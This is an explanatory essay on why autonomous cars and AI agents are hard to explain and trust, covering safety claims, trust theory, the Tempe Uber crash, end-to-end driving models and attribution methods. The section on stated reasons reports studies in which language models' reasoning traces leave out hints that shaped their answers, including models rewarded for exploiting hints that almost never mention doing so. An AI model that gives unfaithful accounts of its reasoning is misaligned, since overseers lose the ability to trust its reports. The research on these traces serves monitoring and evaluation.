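# Public trust in autonomous systems and the difficulty of explaining their safety

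## Safety claims, explanations and trust

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Driverless cars are the most familiar example. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless fleet in the United States, reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but 71% of American adults told the Pew Research Center in February 2026 that they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*).

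A common view is that this gap comes from a lack of explanation. The newest systems run on large trained networks whose inner workings even their builders cannot fully describe, and people who share the road with them want to know why they are safe. Whether better explanations would close the gap depends on several things that people conflate in everyday speech: whether a car is safe, whether anyone can show that it is, whether people trust it, and whether they use it. A car may be safe even if no one can show it, and people may trust a dangerous car or ride in one they distrust because they have no other transport.

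### Driver assistance and driverless operation

SAE International, an engineering body that writes standards for vehicles, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to who does the driving and who has to step in when something goes wrong. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the person behind the wheel must watch the road constantly and remains responsible. At Level 3 the system does all of the driving in limited conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the person must take over on request. At Level 4 the system does all of the driving within set conditions and brings the car to a safe stop by itself if it meets a problem, so the driver's seat can be empty. Level 5 removes the limit on conditions. Engineers call the hardware and software that drive the car at Level 3 and above an automated driving system. Waymo's robotaxis work at Level 4.

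Safety at Level 2 depends partly on the driver watching the road, which a driver who trusts the system too much stops doing, whereas a Level 4 passenger has nothing to watch for and decides only whether to get in. The public does not always distinguish between the two levels. Hoppe, Hagemann and colleagues point out in *Challenges for trustworthy autonomous vehicles* that excessive trust mostly reaches the news through fatal crashes, for instance when a driver left everything to the car while using a phone, and that this coverage can lower trust in the technology as a whole. A Level 2 crash may therefore reduce trust in a Level 4 operator, even though the two cars have different designs and divide the driving differently between person and system.

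The same distinction applies to software. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools over many steps to finish a task. A coding assistant that proposes a change and waits for a programmer to accept it resembles Level 2, while an agent that works overnight with a company's passwords is closer to Level 4.

### What a safety claim contains

A safety claim is a statement that the risk of a specified harm from a system is below a stated rate under stated operating conditions. These conditions are the roads, weather, speeds or tasks for which the designers built the system, and engineers call them the "operational design domain". Nobody can answer "is it safe?" until someone specifies the harm, the rate and the conditions.

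One of Waymo's published figures has all of these parts. The harm is a crash that killed or incapacitated someone, according to the police report. The rate is 0.01 such crashes per million miles, 95% below the benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers in comparable places. The operating conditions are surface streets in five metropolitan areas, with freeways left out of the benchmark. The figure therefore does not cover other conditions, such as a snowstorm in Minneapolis. Changing any part changes the claim. If the harm is any reported injury, for example, Waymo's rate is 0.67 per million miles, 82% below the corresponding human benchmark.

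A safety claim about an AI agent also needs to state a rate and the conditions under which it holds, but the rate is harder to define. A developer might claim that an agent will delete a customer's records less than once in 100,000 tasks, provided that it works on a copy of the database. The claim no longer applies if the agent has access to the live database. Tasks also vary much more than miles do. One task may be renaming a file and another may be moving a hospital's records to a new system, so a buyer learns little from a rate per task unless the developer also describes the tasks.

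A safety claim is a claim that risk is below some limit, not that it is zero. Vehicle engineers define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, defines an unreasonable risk as one "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Hoppe and colleagues observe that the standard leaves open how a development team should put that definition into practice. The rate in a safety claim can be measured, but how low it must be is a social judgment, so two people can accept the same crash figures and disagree about whether they are low enough. If a fleet halved road deaths overall but raised them among cyclists, no explanation of how the cars' software works would settle whether that risk was reasonable.

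### Trust

Much of the research on trust in machines borrows a definition from the study of workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as the willingness of one party "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not it can monitor or control the other. That last condition suits driverless cars well, because a passenger in the back seat needs much more trust in the car than a driver with a foot over the brake.

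Trust in this sense differs from predictability. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a manager who always punishes people for bringing bad news. Because everyone can predict the punishment, nobody risks bringing any. Likewise, a robotaxi that always stopped abruptly for a drifting plastic bag would be predictable, but this would not help people trust it.

In their model, trust depends on the other party's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. The three can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. Trust also depends on people's general propensity to trust, which matters most before they have any information about the other party. Most people are in that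 position with driverless cars, since 93% of the adults in Bishop's analysis had never ridden in one.

The model fits machines imperfectly because Mayer and colleagues meant it for a party that seems to act with a will of its own. Ability applies easily to a car, but benevolence does not. Hoppe and colleagues apply all three qualities to the vehicle itself, which is a stretch. It seems more natural to judge the benevolence and integrity of the company that runs it, such as whether it would take its cars off the road if it found a fault and whether it would report a bad crash honestly. Someone may believe that the car drives well and still refuse to get in because they doubt the company, and an explanation of how the car brakes would not address those doubts.

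*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, adapted the idea to machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and See deliberately replaced "willingness" with "attitude". They follow a psychological framework in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this framework, Mayer's "willingness" is a step closer to behaviour than an attitude is. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude because researchers who treat it as an intention or a behaviour may confuse its effects with those of workload or self-confidence. The difference matters when researchers write questionnaires, but at their core both definitions treat trust as a person's willingness to depend on a system when something is at stake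 and the outcome is uncertain.

### Reliance and calibration

Reliance is what a person does, such as riding in the car or accepting the agent's advice. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See note that an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and reliance without trust is common where people have little choice. For *Trust equals less death*, Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024) interviewed ten people who work in or with the British armed forces and security services. One, who had spent 23 years in the air force, spoke of trusting equipment because the chain of command tells him to. Mayer and colleagues would probably call this cooperation, which can happen without trust when someone more powerful backs the arrangement. Ten interviews cannot show how common this is, but they give reason for caution about inferring public trust from the number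 of rides sold.

Trust can also be too high or too low for a given system. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how well the system performs. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of distrust, they describe operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

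Calibration involves more than whether trust is high or low overall. Lee and See use "resolution" for how sharply a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Resolution is poor if a car improves a great deal and its riders' trust barely changes. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or mode. A rider who feels equally confident about a robotaxi on a dry afternoon and in thick fog has trust of low specificity, whatever its average level.

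### Trustworthiness

Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of a system and its operator that justify depending on them, whereas trust is something a person has in them. One analyst whom Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard interviewed pointed out that you can say you do not trust something and still acknowledge that it is trustworthy.

Engineers tend to define trustworthiness in technical terms. The German electrical engineering association VDE, for instance, divides it into ten properties, including reliability, security, robustness and explainability. According to Hoppe and colleagues, engineers often assume that such properties affect how much users trust a system, but it is often unclear what the effect is or how to test for it. A company can therefore build a system with all ten properties without increasing public trust in it.

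In *What we don't understand about trust*, a talk from June 2013, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should be for people to trust those who deserve it and refuse to trust those who don't. Persuading people to trust more is a poor goal, because some people and institutions are not trustworthy. The clients who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted him too much. To place trust well, people have to judge whether the other party is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. O'Neill would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus, so she thinks little of opinion polls that ask whether people trust teachers without specifying what they would trust them to do. She also argues that institutions cannot rebuild trust, because other people give it. Institutions can only be trustworthy and offer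 usable evidence that they are.

O'Neill's own example of such evidence is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The shop makes itself vulnerable to its customers, and any customer can test the promise. Driverless cars are harder for a rider to test. Someone who rides 5,000 miles a year for fifty years has roughly a 5% chance of ever being in a serious crash at the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, and about a 0.25% chance at Waymo's rate. At either rate the rider will most likely never be in one, so they cannot tell from their own rides which system is safer. Well-placed trust therefore has to rest on evidence that somebody else gathers and that the rider has some reason to believe.

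### Transparency and explanation

Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, testing, performance or failures. People who call for it may want different things. Suppose a robotaxi hits a cyclist at a junction. An engineer will ask how the system works, including whether the sensors detected the cyclist and what the software predicted the cyclist would do. A city official may care more about how well it performs, measured by how many such crashes the fleet has per million miles and whether the number is falling. The cyclist's family will want to know who is responsible, who pays, and who has the power to take the cars off the road.

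An operator can answer one person's question about safety without answering another's. Crash rates do not show why a particular car failed to brake, a full reconstruction of one crash does not show how often such crashes happen, and neither settles who is liable. An explanation here means an account, meant for a person, of why a system behaved as it did or how it generally behaves. Such accounts mostly answer the kind of question an engineer asks, such as why a car failed to brake, but much of the public argument about "black box" systems treats them as though they answered all of these questions.

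More information does not guarantee better judgment. In *Trust and Transparency*, one of the 2002 Reith Lectures, O'Neill argued that transparency destroys secrecy but may not limit the deception and deliberate misinformation that damage trust. A company can publish a lot and still mislead by its choice of what to publish.

### From complexity to distrust

In these terms, the worry about newer systems rests on three claims: autonomous systems are growing more complex, greater complexity leaves people with less explanation, and less explanation leaves them with less trust. Any of the three could be false, though together they sound almost self-evident.

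Whether systems are growing more complex is an engineering question, and the answer depends on what one counts. A single large neural network may have fewer separate parts than the hand-written modules it replaces, but far more parameters.

Whether complexity makes a system harder to explain depends partly on what an explanation has to contain. No person could follow an explanation that traced every calculation in a large enough system, but complexity does not in principle prevent a higher-level description of the system's behaviour. A driver can learn what they need from a pressure gauge without following the molecules in a tyre. Whether trained networks can be summarised as dependably is an empirical question.

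The last link, from less explanation to less trust, is a psychological claim, and there are good reasons to doubt it as a general rule. Hoppe and colleagues begin by asking why people accept that someone may drive after a very limited set of lessons. No one can explain what goes on in a new driver's brain, yet other people still share the road with them. Lee and See go further, arguing that trust guides reliance when complexity makes a complete understanding impractical. On this account, people need trust when explanation is missing, and its absence need not destroy that trust. The link also has defenders. Hoppe and colleagues themselves propose explainability as a way to connect what engineers can measure with what the public feels, and Lee and See include information about a system's process among the things people need for appropriate trust. But appropriate trust may be lower trust, since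 a good explanation of a bad system should put people off, which would count as success by O'Neill's standard.

The chain from explanation to trust does not include how safe the system is. A fleet could become harder to explain and lose the public's trust even as its crash rate fell, and an operator with a worse safety record could gain trust through fluent explanations.

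## Why newer autonomous systems are harder to explain

In *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three kinds of opacity in software. The first is secrecy, where a company or government knows how its system works but does not disclose it. The second is lack of expertise, because most people cannot read code. The third comes from the scale of machine learning. Training adjusts so many numbers to fit so much data that the result does not match the way people reason, and even an expert with full access cannot follow it step by step.

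Disclosure can reduce secrecy. In December 2025, for example, Waymo published an outline of how its driving model works. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) describes this as an attempt to build trust after a few deadly incidents involving pets. A regulator can make up for the public's lack of expertise by hiring engineers. Neither measure does much about the opacity that comes from scale, which grows when developers replace hand-written rules with large trained networks.

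### Sources of complexity

The most obvious reason newer systems are harder to explain is their size. Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model that NVIDIA released in 2026, has 34 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. NVIDIA says the model is three times the size of its predecessors. An engineer could inspect every parameter and still not know why the car braked, because training usually spreads what the network has learned about cyclists, say, across many parameters that also affect other things.

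A system made of simple parts can also be hard to explain if the parts affect one another in unexpected ways. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow called this interactive complexity. His theory grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the reactor core melted. According to the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, four things failed, three of which had failed before and one of which was a newly installed safety device, and the staff could easily have handled any one failure alone. The second factor in Perrow's theory is tight coupling, where steps follow one another so quickly or rigidly that nobody can stop a failure from spreading. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher. Perrow also argues that extra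 warnings and safeguards can create new kinds of accident because they add complexity.

Driverless cars encounter situations that no specification lists. Tech Brew's *UK-based self-driving startup Wayve takes its tech on the road* (2025) describes a demonstration ride in Detroit in which a construction worker gestured at the car from across a junction. The safety operator gestured back and took over. No one could explain what the car should have done without knowing what the worker meant.

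An explanation of how an autonomous system behaves can become outdated when the system is updated. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a continuous cycle in which software flags poor driving in the fleet's records, the company generates better alternatives as training data, and it releases the retrained model after simulation and a safety review. The retrained model may handle a junction differently, so an explanation that was accurate in March may be wrong by June.

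Finally, the safety of an autonomous system also depends on the people and services around it. An autonomous ship, for example, relies on ports, maintenance crews and navigation services, and a hazard can arise from its interactions with any of them. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 research projects on AI, robots and autonomous systems. Only one, on AI for the Welsh ambulance service, had applied a method for understanding the wider workplace. Driverless fleets also have support staff, and SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* reports that senators questioned Waymo about rider support in February 2026.

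### Driving in separate stages

The traditional design for a driverless car divides the work into four stages. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, each with a label, a position and a speed. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path that avoids those places and obeys traffic rules. Control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking.

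Trained networks often do the work inside a stage, particularly in perception, but engineers decide what information passes from one stage to the next. As the car approaches a cyclist, the perception stage might pass on "bicycle, 30 metres ahead, moving at 4 metres per second", which anyone can compare with the video. But if this fixed format has no field for where the cyclist is looking, the planner cannot use a glance over the shoulder, even when the camera records it.

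### The Tempe crash

Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, had separate stages of this kind. On the evening of 18 March 2018, with a safety operator behind the wheel, it struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber and reconstructed the last seconds before the crash. The main steps below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

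| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | System's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Detected her for the first time, by radar |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Detected her by lidar (laser ranging), as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Relabelled her, with no tracking history |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane | Lost the history at each change of label |
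| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Relabelled her, again with no history |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Could no longer steer around her; began a one-second delay in braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The prediction stage used each object's label to assign it a likely goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in traffic, and combined this with the object's earlier positions. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the software dropped the earlier positions, which would have shown the woman moving towards the car's lane. The design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met such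 pedestrians.

Uber deliberately delayed the car's braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than a set limit, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator got no warning that this second had begun, and the car travelled about 19 metres during it. By the end, braking within the limit could not prevent the collision. In that case, the software was designed to give an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

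The data also show that the car slowed from 44.6 to 40.5 mph in the last few seconds for a right turn on its planned route. On video, this might look like a reaction to the pedestrian.

Since investigators could trace these faults to particular rules, Uber could change the rules. The revised software kept an object's history after relabelling it, allowed for people crossing mid-block and no longer delayed emergency braking. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This was the company's own test of a crash it already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how the new software would handle a different crash.

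Even this reconstruction, which gives the label at each moment, doesn't show what in the lidar data made it flip between "vehicle" and "other". Factors outside the software also contributed to the crash. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one a few months earlier, and it switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving.

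The Tempe crash shows how the parts of a system interact, although it was not a "system accident" in Perrow's sense, a term he reserved for cases in which nobody did anything seriously wrong. The driving system reported no faults on the trip, and its one-second delay relied on an attentive operator, but the operator was not paying attention. Perrow complained that investigations tend to blame operators first. The NTSB had a record of each stage, so it could also examine the design that depended on her.

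### End-to-end models

An end-to-end model is a single trained network that turns sensor input into driving actions, without separately designed stages. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a technical paper from NVIDIA, explains that removing the hand-made interfaces between those stages lets developers train the whole system together.

If the Tempe car had run only on such a model, investigators would have had the sensor recordings, a vast set of internal values and the driving commands, but no entry reading "bicycle". Uber handed over its data and the NTSB employs specialists, so neither secrecy nor lack of expertise would have been the obstacle. Investigators could still have run experiments, such as editing the bicycle out of the recording and checking whether the model drove differently. But they would have needed many such trials to infer what they could read directly in Uber's records.

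In practice developers keep or recover some readable outputs. How much these help an investigator depends on whether the car's driving passes through them.

Waymo's fleet runs on a foundation model, a large network that the company adapts to several jobs. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that Waymo trains this model end to end, as Tesla does with its own. One component combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. The components exchange embeddings, lists of numbers whose meaning is learned in training rather than defined by engineers. The model also produces explicit descriptions of objects, their attributes and the road layout.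 Waymo says these outputs let it check the model's correctness and safety during driving, run realistic simulations and score the model's driving in training.

A separate layer on the car checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) presents this layer as protection against the "black box" failures of pure end-to-end systems. The layer can stop a dangerous path, but it doesn't explain why the network proposed it. It also uses machine learning, so Perrow's warning about safeguards applies to it. The list of objects may also leave out something that influenced the path, because the embeddings carry information too. Waymo has a commercial interest in contrasting its system with end-to-end ones. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), its vice-president Srikanth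 Thirumalai warned of the risks of single end-to-end systems, on which competitors increasingly rely.

Wayve, a British company, has built its business on the single network. Its cars have driven in London with safety drivers since 2020, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, and OTPP, a Canadian pension fund that invests in the company, announced commercial robotaxi trials with Uber from 2026. *Wayve*, an outside analysis of its technology, describes readable outputs that engineers decode from the network's internal values, such as the state of traffic lights, the distance to objects and a forecast of the scene. The engineers use these outputs in training, interpretation and safety verification, but the network does not use them directly to decide how to drive. In Tempe, by contrast, the label "bicycle" went into the prediction stage and so helped cause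 what the car did next. If Wayve's engineers decode a traffic light as red, they know the network contained this information, but not how much it affected the driving.

Tesla's design uses even fewer kinds of input. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), a page for a talk by the company's vice-president of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, describes Tesla's driving software as an end-to-end network that uses only cameras, with no radar, lidar or high-definition maps. Teslarati reports that Tesla has built tools to make the network interpretable and testable, including one that reconstructs a scene in 3D within milliseconds. Such a reconstruction could show that a pedestrian was missing or in the wrong place, but it would not by itself explain why the car turned.

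NVIDIA's models also produce a written account of their reasoning. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a model that takes camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a reasoning trace, and then produces a path of 64 points covering about six seconds. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so the trace can influence the path. Alpamayo 2 Super can also name the intended manoeuvre, such as yielding, and answer questions about the scene while marking the relevant objects in the image. NVIDIA says the trace and the path help developers diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. That would restore some of the information the NTSB had in its Tempe investigation, provided the reasons in the trace are the ones that actually determined the path.

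Developers use the largest model in the cloud to train smaller models that run in the car. The large model's trace for a given scene may therefore not describe what the smaller model computed. Converge Digest reports that NVIDIA also runs a classical safety system in parallel with its end-to-end software, so it does not rely on traces alone for safety.

### The case for learned systems

Developers accept these difficulties because they believe that nobody can write rules for everything that happens on a road. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. The lane beside it may be clear, so a rule based only on free space would send the car past the fire, whereas a model with broad knowledge of the world can prompt it to turn around. Elluswamy says it is hard to code by hand the difference between an animal that is about to cross and one that will stay where it is. In an interview with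 Auto Express, Erez Dagan of Wayve argues that safety depends on such rare events. He says Wayve's system can learn from far more of them because it trains on recordings of human driving that people don't need to label.

The Tempe crash gives this argument some support. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, yet its engineers had left mid-block crossings out of the design. A network trained on those drives might have learned about such crossings without anyone writing a rule. But learning from examples works poorly where examples are scarce, and *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that end-to-end models remain brittle in rare, dangerous situations. In NVIDIA's simulations, adding reasoning cut the rate at which the car left the road by 35% and the rate of close encounters by 25%, compared with a version that produced only a path. These results suggest that learned systems can get better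 at rare events, but not that they are safer than a staged design, because the simulations did not compare the two.

Waymo also argues that a few large models are easier to maintain than many small ones. Its engineers found that separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights became a "modular spaghetti" as the system grew. Merging them may well reduce the unexpected interactions that worried Perrow, who noted that engineers often simplify systems over time and that a jet engine is less complex than a piston engine. But the merged network is more opaque in Burrell's sense, because the connections that engineers once wrote down are now among its parameters.

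### AI agents

AI agents present similar problems. An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and an early mistake, such as using last year's price list, can affect every later step even if each one looks reasonable. Every tool the agent uses, such as a search engine, database or email account, exposes it to systems that its developers did not design and that may change between runs. When several agents work together, one may treat another's guess as fact and pass it on, so a complete record of either agent alone would not explain the result. How tightly coupled the system is depends on how its operator arranges the work. A person who approves each payment has time to catch an invoice based on the old prices, but if a second agent pays automatically, the payment may go out before anyone checks the invoice.

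## How explanations are produced and how accurate they are

If a car's driving network has no readable stages, engineers have to produce an explanation of why the car braked. They can change the inputs and see what happens to the output, train the model to write out its reasons, or search its internal values for patterns that people can interpret. All of these methods give explanations that people can follow, but the explanations may not be faithful, meaning that they may not match what caused the system's output. Researchers have therefore devised tests of faithfulness.

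### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides the credit for a model's decision among the parts of its input. The user supplies the model, the input and a baseline, which is a neutral input such as a blank image. The method returns a number for each part. For images, software usually displays these numbers as a heat map in which the brightest patches mattered most.

One widely used method, SHAP, relies on a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. If N is the set of all n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

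φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S ⊆ N∖{i}</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their real values and all others have their baseline values. The last bracket is the change in output when input i is added to S. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The formula therefore adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output when i is added.

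Two hypothetical cars each have a camera and a radar. Car A brakes only if both sensors detect a person, and car B brakes if either does. In the table, 1 means the car brakes.

| Sensors that detect a person | Car A (camera and radar) | Car B (camera or radar) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Camera only | 0 | 1 |
| Radar only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that both sensors detect a person, both cars brake, and the baseline is that neither sensor detects anyone. In car A, adding the camera's detection changes nothing if it is added first and makes the car brake if it is added second, so the camera's Shapley value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. In car B, it makes the car brake if it is added first and changes nothing if it is added second, which again gives ½. The radar's value is also ½ in both cars, so the two explanations are identical. Yet if the radar misses a pedestrian whom the camera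 detects, only car B brakes.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers methods that, like SHAP, are both complete (the numbers add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output) and linear (the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions). For neural networks and other moderately rich classes of model, such a method can do no better than random guessing when someone uses it to infer how the model behaves. The theorem removes any general guarantee, though individual heat maps may still be useful. Bilodeau and colleagues add that running the model many times can work better once the user has a definite question. In the example of the two cars, a single run with the radar switched off would tell them apart.

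Some attribution methods have also failed a more basic test. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the parameters of trained image networks with random numbers. A heat map that reflects what a network has learned should then look very different, but some methods produced much the same map as before. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard statistical analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives.

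Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because they require the model's output for every subset of the inputs. That means four runs for two sensors, about a thousand for ten and more than a billion for thirty. Software for images therefore groups pixels into patches and samples some of the subsets, so its results are approximations.

### Simple stand-in models

Another approach builds a simple model that imitates the complicated one around a single decision. The best-known method is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Suppose a network brakes for a camera image of a cyclist. LIME divides the image into patches, makes many copies with different patches hidden, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the patches, to the network's outputs, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original.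 The user receives a short list of the patches with the largest weights.

The method has a setting for how close a copy must be to the original case to count, and changing it can change the explanation. If all four rows of the table above count equally, the best-fitting sum gives the camera and the radar a weight of ½ each in both cars, just as the Shapley formula does. The two sums differ only in the constant term, −¼ for car A and +¼ for car B, which a list of weights omits. If the "neither" row does not count, the weights become 1 and 1 for car A and 0 and 0 for car B. This is accurate near the original case, where losing one sensor stops car A from braking and makes no difference to car B. But a reader who sees a weight of zero might wrongly conclude that car B ignores its camera.

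An engineer can check a stand-in model by comparing its predictions with the network's on new copies of the image that have grey squares over parts of them. Good agreement on these copies is not evidence that the two will agree on an image of another street. The altered copies may also be unlike anything in the network's training data.

### Stated reasons in language models

A language model can also write its own explanation. Given a question or task, it generates a reasoning trace, then generates its answer with the trace as part of its input. The trace can leave out things that influenced the answer, even when it helps the model answer correctly and looks like a record of how the model did so.

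Nobody can read the internal process directly, so researchers look for inconsistencies in behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) lists several, such as a model justifying the same answer to two contradictory questions. For example, a model might argue that one river is both longer and shorter than another.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025) describes a more controlled test, which added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long trace is not a sign of a faithful one. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

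*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models whose parameters are public. It used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, including a user's suggested answer and information that the model should not have had. Across 41,832 runs, a hint changed the answer 10,276 times. The trace acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did. Because unfaithfulness varies between models, developers may be able to reduce it.

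These percentages depend heavily on how researchers score the traces. According to Young, three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rate also depends on which text is searched, since a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression, though final answers may leave out the hint simply because they are shorter. The test detects only influences that the researchers planted, so a trace that mentions the planted hint may still omit other influences.

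Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that traces may remain highly informative for monitoring even if they do not mirror the model's computation. If an AI agent's trace includes a plan to delete a customer's records, a supervisor has good reason to stop the agent, whatever else the trace leaves out. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the agent is safe.

### Stated reasons in driving models

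A driving model's written reasons may have no effect on how it drives. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that reason, notes that some designs produce the text and the path from the same visual features without making the path depend on the text. Long written reasoning is also too slow for real-time driving, and the survey warns that a faster model may keep the performance gains from training on such reasoning but lose the reasoning's faithfulness.

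Even in designs that use the text to plan the path, what the text means may not affect the driving. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this at Uber with a driving simulator in *VLADriveBench*. They compared what each model wrote with how it drove, then replaced the text with their own to see whether the driving changed.

The stated intention of a research model called ORION to speed up, hold its speed or slow down agreed with its driving between 74% and 100% of the time, depending on the situation. Nguyen and colleagues then took a text that had accompanied braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. This shortened the planned path at 82% of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres over three seconds. Shuffling the words at random had almost the same effect, and replacing the text with the single word "depicts", repeated, nearly doubled the effect. The text therefore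 influenced the driving regardless of its meaning. The researchers attribute the agreement between stated intention and driving to the text and the path both responding to the same images.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 showed almost the opposite pattern. Its text agreed with its driving less often, but a false mention of a car on an empty road left it 20 metres short of its usual position after about six seconds. If a model's reasons guide its driving, an error in them can cause a crash. When the researchers inserted text stating that the road was clear, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the centre in three of four, though it never hit a stopped car that filled the lane. Without the false text, it stopped every time.

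The simulator probably exaggerated these effects. Alpamayo learned from real footage, so simulated images may have weakened its vision and given the text more influence. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested it on real footage in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They either deleted each model's reasoning or changed the decision in it, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the path moved. Since any change of wording might move the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They also checked whether the path that accompanied the original reasoning ended on the side given in that reasoning.

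The first two columns of figures below give the average shift in the path as a share of the shift from blanking the cameras.

| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision changed | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Under 1% | 19% | 71 of 155 scenes |

AutoVLA's path usually ended on the side stated in its text, but deleting the text affected the path more than changing the stated decision did. The text and path may agree because the driving instructions that AutoVLA also receives shape both. For Alpamayo 1.5, changing the stated decision moved the end of the path by an average of 2.1 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane. The meaning of its text therefore affects its path, as it did in the simulator, but the camera input affects it much more.

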